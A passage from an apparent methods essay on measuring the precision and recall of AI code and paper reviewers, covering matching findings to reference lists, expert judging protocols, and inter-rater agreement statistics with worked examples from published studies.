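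Liu and Böhme were judging their own tool, which is a reason for caution, but developers had already patched 11 of the 14 unlisted vulnerabilities. Ten of the 13 false findings correctly described conditions that would make the function unsafe. Other code in the project prevented those conditions, so nobody could have recognised these ten as false from the function alone.

### How often the matching is right

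With hundreds or thousands of findings to compare, most studies leave the matching to a language model. Kumar tested GPT-5.2 as the matcher by taking 30 of its classifications, ten from each of the three groups, and having them redone from the written rules without sight of the model's answers. The two sets agreed in 25 cases. With ten of each label, chance alone would produce agreement a third of the time, so

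$$\kappa = \frac{0.833 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} = 0.75$$

With only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of agreement runs from about 65% to 94%, even though people usually call a kappa of 0.75 substantial agreement. Kumar also compared GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a larger sample of 127 findings. The two models gave the same label 79% of the time, for a kappa of 0.62. Changing the matcher could therefore noticeably shift any model's precision on this benchmark.

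Liu and Böhme report higher agreement. Two doctoral students in security independently labeled 50 findings and agreed with each other on all of them and with the matching model (GPT-5.4) on 48. In the other two cases, the students saw a match that the model had rejected.

That 96% is less impressive than it looks, because most findings match no known vulnerability. Together, the five tools in the study returned 912 findings and found 122 known vulnerabilities. If each vulnerability matches one finding, only about 13% of the findings were matches, and a model that rejected every finding would have agreed with the students on about 43 of the 50. Both errors came from the small group of true matches, where errors affect recall the most.

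A better reason to trust the results is that Liu and Böhme checked every match that GPT-5.4 accepted, for all five tools, and found only one false match. They didn't check all the rejections, so the remaining errors should mostly make the tools look worse than they are. CREED had actually found two of the 11 vulnerabilities it was counted as missing, but GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected the matches. Counting them would raise CREED's recall from 78% to 82%.

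### Real defects that the list leaves out

Even perfect matching can't make up for an incomplete list of known defects. Zhang and colleagues report that each time someone re-reviewed their 50 pull requests, they found real issues missed in the previous review, with no sign that there were no more to find.

To look for more gaps in the list, Zhang and colleagues collected the unmatched findings of 20 review tools and grouped those with similar wording. In 41 groups, at least three independent families of tools had raised the same concern, which is a lot compared with the 136 issues on the list. Ten tools reported an off-by-one error in a piece of styling code, and five reported that a page inserted raw HTML without cleaning it, which could let an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser. The researchers inspected the largest groups by hand and judged many of the concerns to be genuine bugs.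 Others were true but minor, and the experts may have left them off the list on purpose.

Martian also has an interest in this result, because the paper uses the gaps in expert lists to argue for the company's other benchmark, which relies on how developers respond to findings.

Agreement between tools is also weak evidence that a problem is real. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models with similar training may make the same mistakes, and different products may run on the same model. On 22 of the 114 hardware designs in Mahmud's data, at least half of the 12 models misjudged the buggy module, the correct one or both. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, their individual error rates would produce only about six such designs. This doesn't prove that models invent the same defects, because some designs are harder than others and two models can reject the same correct module for different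 reasons. But it does mean that agreement among three tools shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence. The manual inspection is stronger evidence, although Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the 41 groups it confirmed.

They say that an incomplete list makes precision look too low and recall look too high. Precision does look too low whenever a tool has reported some of the missing defects, but the effect on recall depends on the tool. For example, a tool that returns 143 findings and matches 64 of the 136 listed issues has a precision of 45% and a recall of 47%, close to the median of the commercial tools that Zhang and colleagues tested. Suppose that all 41 concerns are real and are added to the list.

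| Missing defects that the tool had already reported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 41 | 45% | 36% |
| 10 of the 41 | 52% | 42% |
| 30 of the 41 | 66% | 53% |

Adding the missing defects to the list raises a tool's recall if the tool found a larger share of them than of the defects already listed. This could easily happen here, because the 41 concerns were selected on the basis that several tools raised them. Adding them would favour tools that resemble other tools, while a defect that only one tool can find would stay off the list and count against that tool.

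### Entries that shouldn't be on the list

Reference lists also contain entries that should not be there. All 20 tools missed six of the issues on Zhang and colleagues' list. Four of the six were minor points of style that experienced reviewers would normally let pass. At least three other entries were wrong or debatable. One was an objection to a feature of Python 3.13, even though the project was written for that version. Another was a complaint about an empty method, but the developer had left it empty deliberately and confirmed that the design was correct.

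Tests can also be wrong, and a few bad ones can distort a whole study. For example, Mahmud removed six of the original 120 pairs because of simulator problems. Three of the six "buggy" modules had the right logic plus an instruction that made the simulator wait before updating an output, so the tests read the old value. The other three differed from the reference only at the very start of the simulation, before the circuit had done anything. In one of these cases, all 12 models correctly judged that the module had no bug.

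These six pairs made up 5% of the benchmark and produced 59 of its 118 apparent missed bugs. Removing them lowered the models' apparent miss rate from 8.2% of the buggy modules to 4.3%. The bad labels also made most of the models seem particularly bad at finding bugs from one code generator, with at least 30% missed. Mahmud traced this to the three modules with delays. After those were removed, nine of the 12 models missed none of that generator's bugs.

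Software tests have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of real programming problems in which hidden tests decide whether a model's code solves the problem. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and an article in The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The 138 problems are 27.6% of the benchmark, so the tests are faulty for at least 16% of the whole set. A study of reviewers that used these tests to label code would label some correct solutions as defective and count a miss when a reviewer accepted them.

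OpenAI's audit is also limited by its choice of problems. It examined ones that models had failed, so it was bound to find mostly errors that had hurt the models. Tests that wrongly accept bad code would turn up more often among problems that models appeared to solve. Re-examining list entries that no tool caught has the same problem. Dropping all six from Zhang and colleagues' list would raise every tool's recall, whether or not the entries were real defects. Mahmud's audit is less affected because it selected modules by how they behaved in simulation (for instance, failing on only one or two outputs in a hundred) rather than by how the reviewers had judged them.

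### Measuring recall without precision

Some studies use a reference list only to measure recall. Luo and colleagues tested whether reviewers do better when they can see a coding agent's *trajectory*, the record of its messages, commands and test runs. Reviewers who saw only the code and the proposed changes recovered 23.0% of the reference comments on average. They recovered 25.9% with the full trajectory and 30.4% with the best of four other ways of presenting it. The study also measures tokens, time and cost, but not precision.

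It would be hard to calculate a meaningful precision from this list. A model writes the comments from differences between the agent's solution and the comparison solution. If both solutions contain the same defect, it won't be on the list, and a reviewer that reports it gets no credit. The model may also miss differences that matter. A finding that matches nothing on the list could therefore be a false alarm, a defect in both solutions, or a defect the model missed, and there is no way to tell which from the list alone.

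In one case from the study, an agent had added a feature to `cattrs`, a Python library that converts data into typed objects. The agent's trajectory contained the claim that the feature would respect any custom conversions developers had set up. A reviewer tested this with a custom conversion that should always produce 999, and got 1 instead. The test shows that the behaviour occurs, whether or not it appears on a list of known defects.

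Gaps in the list distort comparisons of recall less, because every reviewer's findings on the same code are compared with the same list. The comparison could still be unfair if trajectories mainly help with defects that the list tends to omit. A more serious problem, as with planted errors, is that reviewers can raise their recall by reporting more. A reviewer with a trajectory to read has more material to flag, so some of the extra matches may have come with extra false alarms. To find out, someone would have to read the findings that matched no listed defect, as Liu and Böhme did for 27 of theirs.

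## Having experts judge each finding

The most direct way to learn whether the unmatched findings are real is to read them one at a time, as Liu and Böhme did. An expert can do this for any artifact, including a paper or an experimental design that no test suite covers. The result depends on who the expert is, which findings they receive and what they have read before judging them.

### A protocol for judging findings

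If there are too many findings to read, the experimenter should draw a random sample from everything the reviewer returned, before anyone filters or ranks the list. Precision measured on the most severe or most confident findings applies only to those findings. The experimenter should also split comments that contain several complaints before judging begins, so that no judge has to give one verdict to a true claim and a false one. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals in this way. Their 45 scientists judged 2,960 separate criticisms, some written by people and some by language models.

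Each judge should know the subfield and see the original artifact and its requirements as well as the finding. A judge who sees only the finding can miss a line elsewhere that addresses the complaint. For code, the judge should also be able to run it and look up documentation.

To guard against favouritism and copying, the judge should not see who wrote the finding, how severe its author thought it was, or what other judges decided. In the CriticGPT study, contractors tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, so McAleese and colleagues did not let anyone rate their own in the evaluation. Removing names may not hide the source. Kim and colleagues' AI reviewers wrote each criticism as a claim followed by quotations and comments, whereas the human reviewers wrote ordinary paragraphs. Putting every finding into one format would help, though rewriting can change a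 finding's meaning.

It also helps to mix in some findings that the experimenter knows to be false, to measure how often a judge approves something that merely sounds right. Without them, a judge who approves every finding would make any reviewer look accurate.

Experts should label truth, requirements and worth separately, because the answers can differ, and should be allowed to answer "can't tell" so that they don't have to guess. Kim and colleagues asked whether a criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, then whether it came with enough evidence. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than each paper's top-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. On a composite of the three labels, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human 48.2%, although the human would have ranked first on correctness alone. The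 evidence label probably favours the models, since their format called for quotations.

Judges need practice before they start on the real sample, or they will apply the same labels differently. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), which tested critiques of behavioural experiments, agreement between judges was still low after two rounds of practice and became good only in the fourth.

At least two experts should judge each finding independently. With only one judge, any mistake becomes the official answer, and nobody can estimate how many mistakes there were. When two judges disagree, a third expert can decide from the evidence without knowing who gave which verdict. Alternatively, the two can discuss the finding, which requires no third expert and can clear up a misreading. But the more insistent judge may prevail, so the study should keep their original verdicts. If a finding remains in dispute,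 precision can be calculated both with and without it.

Here is a made-up record for CriticGPT's warning that a symbolic link inside `/safedir` can lead to a file outside it:

| | First expert | Second expert | Third expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | Yes | Yes | Not asked |
| Does it violate a requirement? | Yes | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Is it worth fixing? | Yes | Yes | Not asked |
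| Evidence | Opened an outside file through a link | Same test, but the task doesn't define "outside" | Task description |
| Minutes | 6 | 11 | 4 |

The evidence lets a reader check the verdict instead of trusting it. The times show how much effort the verdict took, and very short times may indicate that a judge is approving findings without checking them.

### *To Err Is Human*

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many objective mistakes published AI papers contain, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. Its checker uses one GPT-5 model to look for mistakes and a second to remove false alarms and label as "substantive" any mistakes that could change a result or mislead a typical reader. Across 2,500 papers from the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR, the checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes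 per paper.

To measure precision, the researchers drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one mistake flagged as substantive, then randomly divided the papers among themselves. The judge for each paper decided whether each reported mistake was real, whether it was substantive and what type it was. They confirmed 263 of the 316 reported mistakes, a precision of 83.2%.

The judges had therefore written the study that reports the number. The paper describes no second judge for each mistake and no rule for settling disputes, although it mentions that the annotators sometimes disagreed about which mistakes were substantive. The judges' published remarks respond to the checker's explanations, so the judges evidently read its argument. The study also didn't test the judges with findings known to be false. All of this could have raised the 83.2%, but the data aren't enough to estimate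 by how much.

Many of the verdicts don't depend on the judge's authority, however. One paper claimed that its method never gives two different graphs the same representation. The checker objected to a step in the proof, and the judge built a counterexample. Each of the two graphs had two unconnected nodes, with the values 0 and 2 in one and 1 and 3 in the other. Under functions that met all the theorem's conditions, both graphs got the same representation, the set {0, 1, 2, 3}. Anyone can check this in a few minutes.

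The false alarms show why judges need the original artifact. One paper correctly gave a convergence rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the software that extracted the text lost the square root, and the checker objected to the rate $1/n$. A judge who saw only the extracted text would probably have agreed with the objection. Such errors are failures of the checker as a product, but they are weak evidence about GPT-5's reasoning.

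The sample is the weaker part of the design. Experts checked precision only on papers with a mistake flagged as substantive, about 27% of the 2,500, so it could be higher or lower on the rest. If precision were 83.2% across all the papers, an average of 3.9 of the 4.66 mistakes reported per paper would be real. The study reports a rise at NeurIPS from 3.8 mistakes per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, but these are counts of unverified reports. Without precision for each year, part of the rise could be due to false alarms.

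Bianchi and colleagues measured recall separately, by planting mistakes in five papers that some of them had co-written. They made three copies of each paper with six mistakes per copy, 90 in all, and ran the checker three times on every copy. On average it found 60.0% of the mistakes, ranging from 53.8% of those in cross-references to 66.7% of those in formulas. The precision and recall figures come from different papers and different kinds of mistake, so combining them into one score would be misleading.

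The researchers also compared their own view of severity with the checker's. For the 263 confirmed mistakes, the published totals give this table:

| | Judge: substantive | Judge: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: substantive | 62 | 14 | 76 |
| Checker: minor | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| Total | 86 | 177 | 263 |

The judge and the checker called similar numbers of mistakes substantive, 76 and 86, but they often disagreed about which ones. They agreed on 86% of all the mistakes, but mostly on minor ones. Of the 100 mistakes that at least one of them called substantive, they agreed on 62. One paper, for example, wrongly assumed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite. The checker called this minor and the judge called it substantive.

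The table also leaves out the 53 false alarms, so it doesn't show how often a "substantive" warning is both real and substantive. That share would be 82% if the checker had marked none of the false alarms as substantive and 48% if it had marked them all as substantive.

Finally, the judges assessed the checker's proposed corrections. It offered 207 corrections for a set of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those corrections (75.8%) were right. The checker therefore offered a right correction for only 65% of the mistakes.

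### Judges who don't know the code

Bianchi and colleagues were AI researchers judging AI papers, but judges of code often know the language without knowing the particular program or library. The contractors in the CriticGPT study had a median of five years' experience with Python, yet McAleese and colleagues found that the contractors sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required. In one critique of an encryption function, CriticGPT flagged the name under which the code imported a library and the code's failure to check whether anyone had altered a message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the critique's comments describes a bug that doesn't exist. To tell which, a judge needs to know how that library is installed and how this form of encryption detects tampering.

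Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, ran a bug-finding agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. The agent reads a package and works out rules that should hold for every input, for instance that decoding an encoded value returns the original. It then tries many inputs to find one that breaks the rule, and writes a bug report if it concludes that the bug is genuine. It produced 984 reports.

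Claude Opus 4.1 scored the reports, and the researchers drew 50 at random from the top 80%. Two researchers independently decided whether each bug was valid and, if so, whether they would report it to the package's maintainers. They often disagreed (kappa of 0.31), then discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. They judged 28 of the 50 bugs valid (56%) and 16 both valid and worth reporting (32%). With a revised scoring rubric, the model gave 21 reports full marks. The researchers judged 18 of those valid and 17 worth reporting. This result is encouraging for the ranking, although anyone who knows that a report has full marks may be inclined to believe it.

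Reproducing a failure doesn't settle whether the bug is valid. One of the five bugs the researchers chose to report was that the Easter function in the `dateutil` package returned dates that were not Sundays. The behaviour was real, but the maintainers said it was intended and came from a difference between calendars. The agent also flagged the `LookupDict` class in the `requests` package for not behaving like a dictionary, but a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it isn't supposed to. A judge given the project's past discussions would have had that explanation. Maaz and colleagues acknowledge that judging such varied packages takes expertise in each one. A follow-up, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), relies on developers to confirm or reject the bugs.

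### Outside firms and security findings

Another way to get domain knowledge is to hire outside experts, which also means that the people who built the reviewer don't judge its findings. Anthropic uses its models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and pays outside security firms to check the results. The firms reproduce each problem, decide whether it is a real bug, rate its severity, and write a report for the maintainers.

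According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), six firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November 2026 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The confirmed findings include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, so the rate measures only how often the firms judged a bug to exist. Anthropic warns that the firms may sometimes be wrong.

The models had produced 37,966 candidates in total, which Anthropic defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before any sorting. The firms had therefore reviewed about a sixth of them, and this sample wasn't random because Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity findings. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier step in which the model itself screens bug reports for whether they are "real and interesting".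 Precision over the whole list would be 16% if every unreviewed candidate were false and 99% if every one were real. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't work out the true figure from a rate measured on selected findings. The number of unreviewed candidates grew from 21,119 in May, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026), to 31,590 by November.

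The firms agreed with the model less often about how severe a bug was than about whether it was real. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. The firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, judged 1,587 of them real (90.6%) and 1,094 both real and high or critical (62.4%). Nearly a third of the real bugs were therefore less serious than the model had estimated. A month earlier, Carlini and colleagues had reported that contractors gave exactly the same severity as the model in 89% of 198 reports. The samples differ, which may explain the gap. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected at the time that outsiders couldn't tell how often the model had flagged code by mistake, and agreement about severity doesn't measure that rate.

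The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists separate severity ratings by Claude, the firm and the maintainer, which is good practice. It doesn't mention whether the firms see Claude's rating before giving their own. If they do, some of their agreement with Claude may be deference. A record also has to allow for corrections. The site's November update, for example, lowered three of the published totals, mainly because many of the reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

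### When the finding persuades the judge

A finding usually comes with an argument, and the argument can win over a judge even when the finding is false. One result in the CriticGPT study is easy to misread here, because it neither measures this effect nor rules it out. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. Where it claimed to find a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate run without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of "flawless" answers by that much only 6% of the time.

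The critiques may have led to extra markdowns by pointing out real problems that the first rater had missed, or by persuading raters of problems that weren't real. The two groups of answers also differed, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to. If CriticGPT is any good at picking out bad answers, that group would have had a higher rate even if no one had seen the critiques.

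A little algebra shows how much the 24% leaves open. Let $d$ be the share of the criticised answers for which the critique is right about a serious problem, $a$ the chance that a rater accepts a correct critique, and $p$ the chance that a rater accepts a wrong one. Then

$$\text{share marked down} = d\,a + (1-d)\,p$$

Suppose raters accept 24% of the critiques they see. If they accept every correct critique and no wrong ones, then 24% of the critiques were right, but if they also accept one wrong critique in five, only 5% were right, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to measure how often raters accept wrong critiques by showing them some that are known to be wrong.

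McAleese and colleagues ran one experiment in which they knew the right answers. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early critic model did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't spot the bugs in solutions to such hard problems. The experiment shows that reading a critique doesn't guarantee a better verdict, though it doesn't prove that critiques mislead people.

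Other experiments have found that critiques influence where reviewers look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code either unaided or starting from an automated review. Those who started from a review kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT Plus had raised. Some of those issues were presumably real, so the 89% does not measure how often the review persuaded developers to accept a false one. These developers looked mostly at the places the review pointed to, and they found no more high-severity problems than those working unaided.

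A critique can also make judges agree for the wrong reason. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who rated a paper based on the same AI-written critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to prove much, and the critique may have been fair. But when all the judges of a finding read the same argument, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears to be.

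One way to keep a persuasive argument from swaying experts is to ask for their opinion before they read it. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) did this with a sample from 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. In each pair, one version was based on a published paper and the other had a flaw added by a model. Experts first chose the sounder design without knowing where the flaw was. They then read a description of the flaw and labelled it valid, ambiguous or invalid, so a persuasive description could still affect the label. The study estimates that 86% of the pairs are valid.

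The same approach works for a reviewer's findings. The judge reads the relevant part of the artifact and notes any faults, then reads the finding and gives a verdict. Missing a fault on the first reading doesn't make the finding false, since the best findings are ones people overlook. But when a judge changes their mind only after reading the argument, researchers can ask for evidence, such as a counterexample or a failing input. Calling the file-opening function once would be enough to test the false claim that `/safedir/../etc/passwd` gets through it.

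### What a verdict costs

Kim and colleagues' experts spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, about nine and a half minutes each. They had an average of 36 criticisms to judge per paper, which spread the time needed to read the paper over many judgments. A judge with only one finding about an unfamiliar paper would need longer.

Maaz and colleagues report a cost of $5.56 per bug report. They divide this by the 56% of reports that were valid to get $9.93 per valid bug. By the same method, the cost per bug worth reporting is about $17. These figures leave out the judges' time. They also apply the 56% to all 984 reports, although the sample behind that percentage excluded the lowest-scoring fifth.

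Producing findings is often much cheaper than judging them. Bianchi and colleagues' checker costs less than $0.50 per paper, so running it on the 60 sampled papers would have cost under $30. At the pace of Kim and colleagues' experts, one person would need about 50 hours to judge the 316 reported mistakes. Judging every mistake reported in the 2,500 papers would take about 1,850 hours, and having a second person judge each one would double that.

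## Why experts disagree about what counts as a bug

Two judges who read the same findings will usually disagree about some of them. Sometimes one judge has made a mistake. Often both have the facts right but differ about what the code was supposed to do, and reading the code more closely won't resolve their disagreement.

### Measuring agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of findings to which both judges give the same verdict. It can mislead, because even judges who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

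$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the raw agreement, and $A_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge called as many findings real as they actually did but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The table shows two made-up sets of 100 findings. In both, the judges disagree about eight findings, and each judge calls four of those eight real.

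| | Evenly mixed set | Mostly real set |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges say real | 46 | 90 |
| Both judges say not real | 46 | 2 |
| Disputed | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

In the mostly real set, each judge calls 94 findings real. If each had picked its 94 at random, both would say "real" for 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the findings and "not real" for another 0.36%, so they would agree on about 88.7% by chance. They actually agreed on 92%, which is only 3.3 points above chance out of a possible 11.3.

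The low kappa does point to a real weakness, which is that these verdicts are unreliable for identifying false findings. Of the ten findings that at least one judge called not real, the judges agreed on only two. But the disputes add no more uncertainty to the precision estimate than they do in the evenly mixed set. Depending on how the eight disputes are resolved, precision is between 90% and 98% in this set and between 46% and 54% in the evenly mixed one.

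Real data can be just as lopsided. For *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two people labeled the kinds of information in the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. They agreed 96.6% of the time on whether an issue contained a summary, but nearly every issue did, so kappa was close to zero. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), a study of AI product recommendations, reports 95.1% agreement between two providers on the stage at which recommendations failed. Since about 96% of the failures belonged to one stage, chance alone would produce 93.0% agreement, and kappa is only 0.29. The paper argues that kappa is the less misleading figure.

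These studies often use two other coefficients, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1. Alpha suits studies with more than two judges, missing verdicts, or disagreements that vary in size. Researchers use AC1 when almost every item gets the same verdict, because kappa can then be low even though raw agreement is high. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) calls this behaviour of kappa a paradox and argues for AC1.

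For two verdicts, AC1 replaces $A_e$ with $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of all verdicts that are "real". That is 11.3% for the mostly real set, so AC1 is 0.91, compared with a kappa of 0.29. But two judges who each called a random 94% of the findings real would still get an AC1 of about 0.87. Menzner and Leidner (2026) warn of this problem in *Multi-Label Agreement* and cite an objection by the statisticians Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being estimated. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that the usual labels for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", don't apply to AC1. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one.

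Publishing the counts is better than publishing any single coefficient. Readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer, as well as agreement for each verdict, from the number of findings that both judges called real, the number that both called not real, and the number of disputes in each direction. In the mostly real set, the other judge agreed with 180 of the 188 "real" verdicts (96%) and four of the 12 "not real" verdicts (33%).

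A low kappa isn't always due to lopsided verdicts. Maaz and colleagues' bug reports had a kappa of 0.31, though the two researchers eventually called just over half of the bugs valid. With a split that close to even, the low kappa probably came mostly from disagreement between them.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Experts sometimes disagree because a requirement is ambiguous, as with the warning about symbolic links in the file-opening function. Only the person who wants the function can decide whether a linked file counts as "outside".

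Judges may also assume different inputs. The earlier `average` function crashes on an empty list. One judge may call this a bug, while another assumes that callers always check the list first. In security, judges make assumptions about what attackers can do. A link inside `/safedir` is more worrying if strangers can create files there. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, face a similar problem when they separate ordinary bugs from vulnerabilities.

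Even when judges agree on the facts and assumptions, they can set different thresholds for severity. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, discuss a bug report that Jackrabbit, a content storage system, could use far too much memory with an Oracle database. The researchers reclassified it as an improvement request, reasoning that the program contained no defect and the solution was a more economical algorithm, though an administrator whose server had run out of memory might reasonably still call it a bug.

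Some judges know the project better than others. Another report in the same study was that the web server Tomcat ignored a setting called `compressableMimeTypes`. The developers resolved it by correcting the spelling in the documentation. A judge who didn't know which spelling the code expected could easily mistake the problem for a fault in the program.

And sometimes a judge is simply mistaken. Anyone who accepts the claim that `/safedir/../etc/passwd` gets through the file-opening function has overlooked what `os.path.abspath` does.

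More care prevents only this last kind of mistake. The other disagreements call for a decision about the requirement, a stated set of assumptions, an agreed threshold or better information about the project. Kappa does not distinguish between these kinds of disagreement, so it helps if judges record their reasons as well as their verdicts.

### Five specialists and 24 findings

*Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) illustrates how strongly agreement depends on what a finding is about. The paper's method checks a written specification of an old program against the program's code, so that a team can build a replacement from the specification. A language model writes questions about the program's behaviour and answers them from the code. A model then answers the same questions from the specification alone. Each mismatch between the answers becomes a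 finding that the specification is wrong or incomplete.

Five specialists individually judged 24 findings about CardDemo, a public credit-card application written in COBOL. They could call each finding genuine or a false positive, or say they couldn't tell. The majority called 15 genuine and 7 false positives, and two were tied.

All five specialists gave a definite verdict on 18 of the findings, but they were unanimous on only six of those. On average, two specialists agreed on 61% of the 18, and Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for larger panels, was 0.13. The agreement expected by chance, calculated from these figures, was about 55%, so the verdicts were not very lopsided and the low kappa mostly reflects real disagreement.

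The five specialists disagreed mostly about findings on screens and navigation. The ten findings of this kind received 24 votes for "genuine", 24 for "false positive" and two abstentions. The seven findings about data and business rules, such as which fields a user can edit, received 34 "genuine" votes out of 35. All six unanimous verdicts were in this second group, and all six were "genuine".

The data group also shows why kappa is not enough on its own. Six of its seven findings had unanimous support, and the other had four votes out of five. But Fleiss's kappa for these seven findings alone would be about −0.03, slightly worse than chance, because nearly every vote was the same.

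Erata and colleagues attribute the disagreement over screens to different ideas of what the new system should preserve. A team replacing an old terminal program may want to keep the order of its screens or redesign them. A specification that leaves out the old order is defective only if the team wants to keep that order. Reading the COBOL more carefully won't reveal what the team wants, so Erata and colleagues say that the intended scope has to be explicit.

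In another of their panels, three of the five specialists judged whether questions written by the model were about business behaviour or were technical noise. Leaving out one question they had discussed together, all three gave a definite answer on 19 questions and were unanimous on 16 of them (kappa = 0.77). The panels differed in size and material, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the specialists weren't just inconsistent, since some of them could clearly agree when the question was narrower.

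The sample of findings was small, and a model had already screened out some suspect ones. The grouping by subject is descriptive and was meant to help explain the variation in votes. But with splits of 34 to one and 24 to 24, the difference between data and screens is hard to explain by chance alone.

The screening model's verdicts matched the majority's on 15 of the 22 findings without a tied vote. Some mismatches arose because the specialists judged whether the specification was complete, while the model judged whether the reported defect followed from the code and the document.

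### A described bug is easier to agree on

McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate CriticGPT's critiques on a seven-point scale with "I'm unsure" in the middle. These raters also agreed more about whether a critique had caught the described bug than about whether it contained nitpicks or had missed severe problems. They had a description of the bug and only had to check whether the critique mentioned it, but they had to decide for themselves which other problems were trivial or severe.

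The contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the code was a poorly rated answer from ordinary ChatGPT data. They agreed significantly more when the code contained an inserted bug and came with a description of it. The two sets contained different code, so the description may not explain all of the difference in agreement.

Disagreement may also have harmed the models trained on these ratings. Critics trained only on comparisons of unmodified code did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the lower agreement on such comparisons produced a worse reward model, the component that scores critiques during training.

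However, whoever wrote the description of a reference bug has already decided that it counts as a bug, and the raters work from that decision. Raters who largely agree about a supplied bug might still disagree about a finding that nobody had described in advance.

### Bug reports that weren't about bugs

People disagreed about what counts as a bug long before language models began to review code. Herzig and colleagues examined 7,401 resolved reports from five open-source Java projects and concluded that 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs did not require a fix to the program's behaviour. Developers had instead improved something that worked, corrected documentation, added a feature or reorganised code.

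The 33.8% includes real problems, such as the misspelled Tomcat setting, which counts because the fault was in the documentation. Herzig and colleagues suspect that users tend to file anything they didn't expect as a bug, that "bug" is the default label in many tracking systems, and that developers rarely correct the label after fixing the problem.

Herzig and colleagues spent 725 hours sorting the reports. One researcher sorted them all, and a second re-sorted the 3,093 that the first thought were mislabeled, without seeing the first's choices. They disagreed on 340, or 11%, although the paper gives the agreement rate as 94%. Agreement may have been easier because the second researcher saw only reports that the first had doubted. Nobody rechecked the reports whose labels the first had accepted, so Herzig and colleagues consider their rates of wrong labels a lower bound.

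Later studies found similar rates. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) examined 11,295 issues filed as bugs in Apache projects and found that 42.3% were not bugs in the median project. In a sample of issues filed as something else, only 1.3% were bugs. In *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results*, Asad, Yasir and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini to classify over 55,000 supposed bug reports from five benchmarks and estimated that an average of 34.8% were not bugs. Two of the researchers also labeled 382 reports by hand, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.842, and the model's labels mostly matched their final labels.

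The similar rates are less independent than they look, because Asad and colleagues used Herzig's categories and the Apache study was designed as a partial replication of Herzig's. These rates show that other people, and even a small language model, can apply much the same definition and get similar results. *A Bug or a Suggestion?* (2019) roughly estimated that only 10–15% of its issues, drawn from 23 GitHub projects, were misclassified, and acknowledged that different reviewers may apply different standards.

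Asad and colleagues also showed how much the definition matters by having the same model classify 5,591 of Herzig's hand-labeled reports under three sets of instructions. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall they reported.

| Instructions to the model | Precision on bugs | Recall on bugs | Reports called bugs, per 100 in Herzig's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of categories, such as bug, feature and documentation | 61% | 98% | 161 |
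| Herzig's original guidelines | 91% | 65% | 71 |
| Asad and colleagues' revised guidelines | 83% | 88% | 106 |

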